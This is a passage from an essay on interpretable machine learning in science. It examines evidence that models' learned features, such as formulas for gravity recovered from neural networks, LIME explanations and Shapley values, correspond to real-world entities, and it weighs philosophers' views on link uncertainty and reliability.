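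The networks still had to learn how the force depends on distance, mass and charge, and the formulas recovered this dependence. When Cranmer and colleagues applied symbolic regression directly to a simulation of six bodies, without a network, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted badly.

### Newton's law from the solar system

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. It used positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from HORIZONS, a NASA service, with 30 years of data for training and three for validation. HORIZONS computes these orbits from gravitational models fitted to observations, although the paper describes the data as real observations. The law the researchers were looking for had therefore already shaped the data.

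Their network had more physics built into it than Cranmer and colleagues' did. It computed one force for each pair of bodies and applied it to both in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires. It then divided the total force on each body by an adjustable number to get the acceleration, as his second law requires. That number therefore had the role of a mass. The researchers fixed it at 1 for the Sun but did not supply its value for any other body. They also rotated the solar system at random during training so that the network would not be biased towards any direction.

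The network predicted accelerations with a relative error of about 0.2%. Lemos and colleagues then fitted formulas to the part that computes the pairwise force, using 500 examples. The search tested more than 100 million candidates, and the one with the highest score was

$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G\,M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r},$$

which is Newton's law written with directions.

The adjustable numbers differed from the true masses by 9.1% on average. This is better evidence of correspondence than the formula alone, because the masses are known independently and the network never received them. The errors tended to be largest for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so the network could give Mercury the wrong mass and still predict every orbit well.

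The formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. When the researchers then put it into the network in place of the learned force and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula is therefore correct about gravity but only approximately correct about what the network computes, partly because the search is biased toward simple formulas and the true law happens to be simple.

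Lemos and colleagues say that their result was possible only because of the assumptions they built in, and Oh and Jin make the same point about restricted models. But those assumptions did not include the inverse-square law. Newton's second and third laws are also compatible with a force that falls with the cube of the distance, and the data ruled that out.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

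In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, a general-purpose network with no physics built in, on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer had 109 million parameters. Each solar system was a sequence of positions, with every coordinate rounded into one of 7,000 bins, and the transformer had to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R squared above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

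The researchers tested whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics by training it further on small new tasks and checking how it generalised, without looking inside it. In one test, they made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the quantities that matter in Newton's theory, such as relative positions and velocities, and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

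In a second test, they trained the transformer to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the other forces poorly. As a control, they gave the true state of each planet to a very simple method that copies from the two most similar labelled points, and it predicted the forces well.

Finally, they trained the transformer to output the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its answers. They did this for five random samples, which they call galaxies.

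| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same search recovered Newton's law from the control's answers in all five samples, so the search was capable of finding it.

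Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas are weak evidence for that. The cosine of a number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1, so the second, third and fifth formulas can't vary by a factor of two, while the planets' masses alone varied by a factor of up to 10,000. All five samples also came at random from the same test set and the same trained model. A formula that described the model well on one sample should do reasonably well on the others, so most of these five probably describe it badly. The control still shows that the transformer's answers did not follow Newton's law.

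The control also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. In these simulations the planets do not affect one another and the Sun stays still, so a planet's orbit contains no information about the planet's mass, just as Mercury's did not, but the force depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data.

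This objection does not apply to the test on our solar system, which rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. For another transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly move each other, the result was $m_1/e^r$, again not Newton's law. So the hidden masses probably do not explain the whole failure.

### Ellipses and forces

Another possible explanation is that the transformer could predict orbits without computing forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, and a network could likewise fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and use it to predict the next ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested this idea by training their own small transformers on simulations of a single planet. They used exact coordinates rather than bins, added noise to the inputs during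 training, and varied how many past positions the transformers could use. They then fitted linear probes to the transformers' internal activity. The probes' R squared values were approximately as follows.

| Past positions available | Probe for the force | Probe for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short memory leads to a Newtonian model and a long memory to a Keplerian one. The pattern is striking, but the researchers did not report changing the activity to check whether the transformers use what the probes found. The force is also easy to read from successive positions. If $p_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $a_t$ its acceleration, then for short time steps

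$$p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1} \approx a_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

A transformer that receives two positions and accurately predicts the third therefore has almost everything a linear probe needs to recover the force. This cannot be the full explanation, because the transformer with the longer memory also had those positions, and its force probe did worse.

If the Keplerian reading is right, the transformer's features do correspond to something real, since an orbit has a length and a width. Vafa and colleagues would then have failed to find Newton's law because they looked for the wrong real quantity. Their simulated planets move in exact ellipses, so nothing in the training data favoured forces over ellipses. The Keplerian and Newtonian accounts would give different predictions for three stars of similar mass, whose orbits are not ellipses.

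Liu and colleagues did not establish that Vafa and colleagues' transformer works this way. In the released version, they could recover a coordinate from the vector for its bin with a linear probe, but with an R squared of only 0.86. They argue that a network with such a poor map of space cannot compute distances, let alone forces. But this network predicts positions very accurately, so it must have precise information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored in a way that linear probes miss.

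### Whether the network or the reading failed

The favourable and unfavourable cases differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain the results.

| | Cranmer and colleagues | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Graph network | Graph network | Transformer |
| Masses | Given | Learned, one number per body | Not given |
| Trained to predict | Acceleration | Acceleration | Next position |
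| Formula fitted to | Message function | Pairwise force function | Outputs after further training on forces |
| Law recovered | In up to 8 of 8 tests | Yes | No |

The training target probably mattered a great deal. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the graph networks were in effect learning to predict the total force on each body, and only had to split that total among the pairs of bodies. The transformer was given force data only during its further training.

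The formulas also describe different things. In the graph networks, a formula describes a component of the trained network, but not how the hidden units inside it do the calculation. In the transformer, it describes the outputs of a model altered by further training. If that formula is wrong, the original transformer may not have represented forces, or it may have represented them in a way that the further training did not use.

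Another experiment suggests that a model can contain a law in some form and still fail to apply it in a test like this one. Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. Yet language models of this kind can state Newton's law when asked.

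The failure still matters if we want such a model to apply what it has learned to new problems, which was Vafa and colleagues' main concern. They showed that the transformer predicted orbits accurately without being good at predicting forces.

### Recognising the right formula

In all of these studies, the researchers knew which formula they were hoping to find. Some of the wrong ones would have been easy to reject anyway. One of Cranmer and colleagues' failures, for a $1/r$ force, was

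$$\frac{0.041 + m_2 \cdot (0.021 \text{ if } \Delta z > 0,\ \text{otherwise } 0.067)}{r},$$

which makes the pull of a body depend on whether it is above or below. A physicist would distrust this without knowing the law. But another failure, for springs in three dimensions, was $0.57\,\Delta y + 0.32\,\Delta z$. It is short and tidy, and resembles the rule for a spring that pulls in proportion to its length. The simulated springs actually had a natural length of 1 and pushed back when they were shorter than that. Someone who did not know this could easily have accepted the formula.

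The search score could not have replaced knowledge of the true law, because it measures only how well a formula balances simplicity against agreement with the network. Liu and colleagues point out that a researcher also has to know what to look for before fitting a probe.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that success in cases where we know the underlying reality can give us more faith in a model's predictions where we don't. This is reasonable if the new case resembles the old ones, but we often cannot tell beforehand how similar they are. A method that works for forces between pairs of bodies may not work for a disease in which dozens of factors interact.

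Cranmer and colleagues also tried their method on a problem without a known answer. They trained a graph network on 215,854 simulated halos, which are clumps of dark matter, to predict from the properties of nearby halos how much denser than average each halo's surroundings are. The formula their method produced had an error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. In a separate test, they withheld the densest 20% of cases from training. On those cases, the formula's error was 0.089 and the network's was 0.142.

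These results are good evidence that the formula predicts well, including outside the range of its training data, but weaker evidence that its terms correspond to separate parts of the physics. When the researchers removed the halos' masses from the data, the method returned a similar formula, with an error of 0.120, in which the relative speed of neighbouring halos replaced the mass. They could interpret the speed as a proxy for mass because they already knew that a heavier halo's gravity pulls nearby matter to higher speeds.

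## What other evidence can connect a model's features to the world

Most researchers who use a black-box model have no known law to compare with what it has learned, so they need other kinds of evidence. A surrogate can help them decide what to look for. It can also give them a reason to distrust the model when it suggests that the model relies on something already known to be irrelevant.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

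Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME could expose it. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

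The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf, and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions and answered the questions again.

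| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused much of this change, although the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The counts also imply that at least one student mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier.

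LIME highlighted patches of snow, but the students relied on their own knowledge, not LIME's output, to recognise that snow is a bad way to identify a wolf. If LIME had highlighted the fur around the ears, most of them would probably not have known whether wolves and huskies differ there. The highlighting might have reassured them without giving them any evidence that the classifier had learned what a wolf is.

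In another experiment in the same paper, which also depended on what people knew, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort online messages about Christianity and atheism. The first learned from the unaltered messages, including headers and authors' names that happened to go with one side or the other. The second learned from the messages after the researchers had removed many of these clues. The first classifier was more accurate on test messages from the same collection (94.0% compared with 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about religion (57.3% compared with 69.0%).

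People with a basic knowledge of religion could usually tell which of two classifiers was better by reading explanations of their predictions. Other participants read explanations of the worse classifier's predictions and marked words that seemed irrelevant. When the researchers retrained the classifier without those words, it did better on the websites. Participants didn't need training in machine learning to see that a message's header has nothing to do with theology.

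### Cues that nobody suspects

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran simulations in which they labelled a quarter of the features untrustworthy and assumed that users could recognise them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted misleading signals in training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on those signals. They then tested explanations that score parts of the input, explanations that measure the influence of concepts, and explanations that rank the training examples that mattered most.

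When users did not know which signal to look for, the explanations were ineffective at revealing it, especially if it was something like a blurred background. For example, if a map highlights the background of an image, the user still has to guess whether the model is using the blur, the colours or the objects in it.

Adebayo and colleagues also found cases in which methods that score parts of the input wrongly indicated that a model relied on a misleading signal. So even a surrogate's evidence against a model needs checking. Researchers can change the suspected cue in the input and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on chest X-rays.

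*Post hoc Explanations* may not settle this question, since *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. Even when an explanation detects a cue, recognising the cue as spurious still requires knowledge about the subject or the data.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

The philosophers Zednik and Boelsen treat explanation methods as tools for scientific exploration that can suggest where researchers should look next. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) complain in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that this account is vague about how the model relates to the phenomenon. The vagueness does little harm if researchers treat the explanation only as a suggestion, because they can test it wherever it came from.

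Sullivan similarly says in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that the models themselves indicate possible causes, which further research must justify, but do not support causal claims.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists can tolerate imperfect fidelity because the important relation for them is between the explanation $g$ and the phenomenon $f$, and an explanation that only approximates the model $h$ may still lead to a hypothesis worth testing. I think this is right about discovery, but showing that the model has a feature corresponding to the hypothesis takes separate evidence from confirming the hypothesis. A chemist could get a true idea from an unfaithful explanation, and the experiment that confirmed it would not show whether $h$ had learned the same thing.

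### What people already know about the subject

Existing knowledge can make it more or less plausible that a model's features correspond to real-world entities, even before anyone examines the model. Sullivan uses such knowledge to distinguish the network that identifies melanoma from the one that predicts sexual orientation, although both are equally opaque. Doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to intervene. But existing evidence counts against the theory that prenatal hormones shape both sexual orientation and the face, and against a general link between facial features and orientation.

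The data for the second network also rested on doubtful assumptions. All the photographs showed white Americans on dating websites. The researchers assumed that sexual orientation is fixed and binary, and that people who are openly gay on such websites are representative of gay people in general. The melanoma network was trained mostly on images of white skin and is unreliable for other skin tones, so any claim about what its features correspond to should be limited to white skin.

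Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* also contrasts how the models work internally. Saliency maps showed that the second network relied on grooming, whereas the theory required the prediction to depend on the shape of the face. The maps therefore gave evidence against a correspondence between the network's features and the world.

Prior knowledge is less useful when it supplies both the explanation and the evidence for it. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) discuss a network that identifies tumours with microsatellite instability, a condition caused by faults in DNA repair that helps predict whether immune therapy will work. The network produces eight heatmaps along with its classification. One highlighted mucus-rich tissue, which pathologists already associate with these tumours.

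Boge and Mosig object that this does not test the mechanism, since researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to interpret the map. That is true, but the map still provides some evidence about the network. If it had highlighted the edge of the slide or a pen mark, the pathologists would have had good reason to worry. A map that agrees with current theory makes it somewhat more likely that the network uses relevant tissue, but it adds little to what is known about the disease.

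### Separating an entity from its companions

Boge and Mosig think that researchers should hold explanations derived from a model to the same standard as any other scientific explanation. An explanation has to make predictions that could fail, or it is no better than a "just-so story". The most useful predictions are those that a rival explanation does not share. If $H$ and $H'$ are two explanations and $E$ is a new observation, then

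$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H' \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(H')} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid H')}.$$

Suppose $H$ is the hypothesis that a classifier responds to the shape of a wolf, $H'$ is the hypothesis that it responds to snow, and we find them equally likely at first. Under either hypothesis, the classifier would answer "wolf" for a wolf in snow with a probability of, say, 0.9. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so observing this answer doesn't change the odds, however often we repeat the test. For a wolf on grass, the probability might be 0.9 under $H$ and 0.1 under $H'$. If the classifier answers "wolf" in this case, the odds in favour of $H$ rise to 9 to 1.

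The choice of test data matters more than the amount. The websites about religion were informative because the subject of a text was not tied to the names of the people who wrote about it in one collection of messages.

The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig use as an example, shows how long a useful proxy can delay this kind of discovery. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and in 1797 the British navy began giving all its sailors a daily ration. Yet for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed without explanation. Boiling the juice to preserve it, storing it in copper, and replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes had all made it less effective.

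"Citrus juice" predicted recovery well as long as the juice contained enough vitamin C, which researchers identified as the active substance in 1933. Juice with too little of the vitamin failed, which showed that citrus juice itself was not the cure. A network trained only on records of sailors who had received fresh lemons could have learned a feature for citrus and predicted their recovery very well. But those records could not have shown that the feature stood for something that accompanied the cure, rather than for the cure itself.

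Sometimes researchers have to create the unusual cases themselves. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling on water, one possible explanation was a vital force in living matter. He then tried particles of inanimate material, and they jiggled too. He could plan this test because he had a specific rival explanation in mind. A researcher who has not thought of snow or copper pipes as a possible explanation will not know which cases to collect. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difficulty with unknown cues.

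Sullivan also suggests comparing several models and several explanation methods. This can expose an accident of training or a fault in one method, but not a proxy that all the models share, such as snow.

### Agreement with independent measurements

Boge and Mosig describe a study in which Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to classify tissue images as tumorous or not. The network also mapped the regions that mattered for its decision. These regions might have been tumours, or the network might have been responding to something like bright pixels. The images could not settle this because they contain no direct molecular evidence of cancer, so the researchers went back to the tissue, stained it with hematoxylin and eosin, and marked the tumour regions separately. The results were consistent with the network's maps.

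Boge and Mosig regard this as progress in understanding the network more than in understanding cancer. Researchers need that understanding of the network to judge whether its features correspond to real things. The stain identified the tumour independently of the network, so its results could have contradicted the maps. The comparison doesn't rule out some other explanations, because a feature for something that always surrounds a tumour would produce much the same map. Boge and Mosig mention a stricter test, in which researchers cut out the highlighted regions and look for the mutations or patterns of gene activity that characterise cancer.

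The same approach can give a new meaning to a number that a model already produces. The protein model AlphaFold2 reports how confident it is about each part of a predicted structure. Guo and colleagues compared this confidence with how much each part moves in physical simulations, and found that it carries information about flexibility. Without the simulations, a low value could simply have meant that the model was unsure. (The simulations are models too, so the comparison is only as good as the physics in them.)

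An independent measurement can connect a feature to a real-world entity only if it measures that entity. Sullivan discusses research on racial bias in police stops in the United States, in which officers recorded each driver's race as they perceived it. To reduce errors, the researchers suggested that a third party could judge race from the driver's licence photograph instead. If a network learned a feature that matched the original records perfectly, the feature would correspond to the race officers perceived. For some questions about bias, perceived race may be more useful than the driver's own racial identity, but it would be a mistake to report the feature as that identity without checking whether the two match.

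### What a model's outputs can reveal about the data's source

Freiesleben and colleagues propose a way to learn about the world from a model without matching its parts to anything. Many traditional scientific models are what they call "elementwise representational", meaning that every variable, relation and parameter stands for something in the phenomenon. Their example is a researcher who predicts the mathematics grades of students in Portugal from their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20. Her fitted model is

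$$\hat{y} = 10.46 + 0.77\,(p - 12.55),$$

where $p$ is the grade in Portuguese and 12.55 is its average. The number 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade of a student who is average in Portuguese, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics.

The researcher then trains a neural network on all the available information about the students. This reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but no one can read the network's weights in the same way. Freiesleben and colleagues think trying to do so is hopeless for current networks, because a network spreads what it has learned over many elements. They argue that only the model as a whole represents the phenomenon, and that researchers should therefore study its overall behaviour.

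The simplest such question is what grade in mathematics students with a given grade in Portuguese get on average. Let $f(x)$ be the true average mathematics grade of students with characteristics $x$. If we average $f$ over all the students whose Portuguese grade is $p$, we get the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_p = p\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_p = p\bigr].$$

Here $X$ stands for all of a student's characteristics, $X_p$ for the Portuguese grade among them, and $Y$ for the actual mathematics grade. We do not know $f$, but a good network approximates it, so we can average the network's predictions $h(X)$ instead.

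For example, suppose that 80% of students with a 15 in Portuguese have never failed a class, and that the network predicts an average mathematics grade of 13 for them and 8 for the other 20%. The estimated average mathematics grade for students with a 15 in Portuguese is then $0.8 \times 13 + 0.2 \times 8 = 12$. The proportions have to come from students with a 15. If only half of all students have never failed a class, a method that ignored the connection between failures and Portuguese grades would use 50% and return 10.5. That number may be informative about the network, but it is the wrong estimate for students with a 15 in Portuguese.

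Freiesleben and colleagues call a method that answers such questions a property descriptor, and they also require an estimate of its uncertainty. The error from the network is the average difference between $h$ and $f$ among the students in question, so a network with a good overall score can still have a large error for an unusual group. The method also assumes that the data come from the same population as the students we want to know about.

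A surrogate can support a conclusion about the world. If we fit a sufficiently flexible curve by least squares to the network's predictions for real students, with their Portuguese grades as the only input, the curve estimates the same average. But this conclusion is about the students' grades and relies only on the network's outputs. Two networks with the same outputs would give the same estimate even if their hidden features had nothing in common, so the estimate's success is no evidence that any of those features corresponds to something real.

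The estimate also isn't evidence of causation. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that, without further assumptions, such methods reveal only associations. For example, students who work hard may do well in both subjects. If that explains the whole association, extra lessons in Portuguese could raise a student's Portuguese grade from 12 to 15 without improving their mathematics, although the estimate for students who already have a 15 would still be correct.

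### Experiments on the phenomenon

To find out whether the lessons improve students' grades, someone has to give the lessons to some students and not to others, preferably at random. Switching off a unit inside a network can't show this, because it only shows what the network's output depends on.

Boge and Mosig's most detailed example, a study by Feldmann and colleagues, involves both the model and the world. The study trained random forests to distinguish compounds that act on two biological targets from compounds that act on only one. It used Shapley values to find the atoms that contributed most to the predictions. In several of the compounds with two targets, these atoms formed the structure of caffeine. A few compounds with only one target also contained caffeine, and the forests misclassified almost all of them. These mistakes are good evidence that the forests used caffeine, or something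 very close to it, as a sign of two targets.

The chemical hypothesis is that the caffeine structure causes compounds to act on both targets. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which a separate class of molecules containing caffeine also acted on two targets. Boge and Mosig conclude that a real connection with caffeine is the only reasonable explanation left.

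That claim seems too strong, because a search for supporting studies can easily miss failures, and the 2008 study does not show what similar molecules without caffeine would do. The misclassified compounds also show that caffeine alone is not enough to produce the effect. The study supports the hypothesis, but the further work Boge and Mosig propose would test it better. Chemists could alter the caffeine structure in a compound and check whether it still acts on both targets. If that proved impractical, they could compare a large and varied group of compounds containing caffeine with a similar group without it.

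If these experiments succeeded, the case for correspondence would be fairly good. It would need both results, because the forests' mistakes would support the claim that the forests use the structure, and the experiments would support the claim that the structure has the effect.

### How much people need to know about the model

Philosophers disagree about how much of this evidence has to concern the model itself. Sullivan originally held that link uncertainty limits understanding much more than opacity does. She suggested reducing that uncertainty with further statistical models, clinical trials and studies that follow patients over time, none of which requires looking more closely at the network.

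According to Boge and Mosig, Räz and Beisbart accept this only for a weak kind of understanding. People can come to know a subject better through a model they do not understand. But Räz and Beisbart argue that to explain why something happens, people would have to know which features the network uses and how it combines them. Otherwise the network might predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

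AlphaFold2 is a good test of the disagreement. It learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, so much evidence connects its predictions to real proteins. It has given biologists the probable shapes of many more proteins, but it does not provide a mechanism that explains why proteins fold as they do. Boge and Mosig conclude that that kind of understanding requires more than a strong link to evidence. Like Räz and Beisbart, they want explanations of what a model has learned, but they disagree that anyone has to understand how the model works in general, because knowing which information it uses can be enough.

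Räz and Beisbart are clearly right that we need evidence about the model to answer the narrower question of whether a learned feature corresponds to something in the world. Sullivan's later work comes close to accepting this. She now describes an internal problem as well as an external one, because researchers have to verify that the dependencies they extract from a model reflect how it works. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much detail researchers need, which Sullivan says depends on the question.

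She also thinks that it depends on what is at stake. Let $a$ be the harm of accepting a claim that is false and $b$ the harm of rejecting it if it is true. If $p$ is the probability that the claim is true, accepting it does less expected harm when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If wrongly accepting a claim is as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, a probability just above 50% is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is 19 times worse, the threshold is 95%. Sullivan argues that claims about reading sexual orientation from faces need especially strong evidence because people have used similar theories to justify racism, sexism and eugenics, and because gay people face widespread discrimination. This is a good reason to require more evidence, but it does not make the claim less likely to be true. A harmless claim about a learned feature can be accepted on less evidence and can still be just as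 poorly supported.

### Machine-learning models as phenomenological models

Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan credits black-box models with too much explanatory power. Sullivan compares them to toy models such as Schelling's checkerboard, which propose a possible mechanism. Jensen instead compares them to phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without giving its cause. For example, a table that predicts tides from past records is closely connected to real tides, but someone could use it for years without learning that the Moon helps cause them.

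According to Jensen, a machine-learning model is already grounded in evidence because it was fitted to data. Jensen sees the main obstacle to understanding as "mechanism uncertainty", or not knowing what causal process produces the dependencies the model has learned.

This seems to me a better description of many cases. The chest X-ray networks found real dependencies in their data, but it was unclear what produced them. Disease produced the ones involving the lungs, while the way researchers had combined images from different sources produced the ones involving the laterality markers. The Deep Patient model fits too, since its developers suspected that doctors' testing habits explained part of what it had learned.

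However, the change of terms does not make correspondence easier to establish. If we know only that a dependency exists, we still have to find out which real thing accounts for it and which of several dependencies the network uses. In the X-ray data, the lungs and the markers were both correlated with the diagnosis, and knowing the mechanism behind each correlation would not have shown how much a particular network relied on either.

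### Believing reliable outputs without correspondence

Many users don't need to know whether a model's features correspond to real-world entities. The philosopher Juan Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing a system's results because a reliable process produced them, even if they cannot follow that process. According to Oh, Durán divides the indicators of reliability into three groups. The first concerns how well engineers designed, built and maintained the algorithm. The second concerns its place in scientific practice, including whether it implements accepted theories and how experts assess it. The third concerns how scientific communities come to accept it.

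On this view, a doctor could be justified in believing the sepsis network's predictions even if none of its 100 hidden numbers stood for failing breathing. Like Oh and Jin, I find this convincing for the kinds of predictions people have tested the network on. Requiring correspondence before believing any output would rule out a lot of useful knowledge.

Oh wants to extend the same reasoning to explanations, so that scientists could rely on an explanation method if it had passed enough checks. This is harder because people can compare a prediction with what later happened, but, as Oh acknowledges, they rarely have correct explanations to compare with a method's output. Oh also acknowledges that researchers dispute whether a correct explanation exists in many cases.

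The physics experiments are an exception because the researchers knew the true law, but a method that succeeded there may not work for a disease. Community acceptance would be a poor substitute, because the popularity of LIME and SHAP does not show how often the variables they select are causes.

### Using a readable model instead

As Sullivan reports, Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable in principle, where these have similar predictive accuracy to black boxes. This would avoid much of the difficulty. If the model itself is a short list of rules, people can read which variables it uses, without a separate surrogate and without inferring them from the model's behaviour.

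Replacing the black box with a readable model removes the uncertainty about how $g$ relates to $h$, since they are now the same model, but it doesn't change how the model relates to the world. For example, the readable model of Portuguese students' grades is meant to help study language and mathematical skills, but the only data available are grades, which are proxies for those skills. A student's grade may also reflect attendance, the teacher's standards or how well the student copes with exams, and being able to read the number 0.77 does not tell us how much each contributes.

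The meaning of 0.77 also depends on which other variables are in the model. If hours of study were the only link between the two grades, 0.77 could fall to 0 when the researcher added hours of study as a second variable, even though both models would be perfectly readable. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly point out that conclusions drawn from such a model are only as valid as its assumptions, such as the assumption that the relationship follows a straight line.

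A readable model can even lead to worse conclusions than a complex one if those assumptions are badly wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues cite the statistician Leo Breiman, who used a medical example to show that analysing a trained complex model can lead to more correct conclusions about a phenomenon than using a standard readable model. The students' data do not show which approach is better, because the network's error was lower partly because it used far more variables than the formula, which had only one.

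Still, Rudin's preference has a practical advantage for anyone who wants to establish correspondence. In the pneumonia project, researchers noticed the misleading pattern about asthma because one of their models was readable. The asthma variable was correctly named, and they next needed information about intensive care, which neither model contained.
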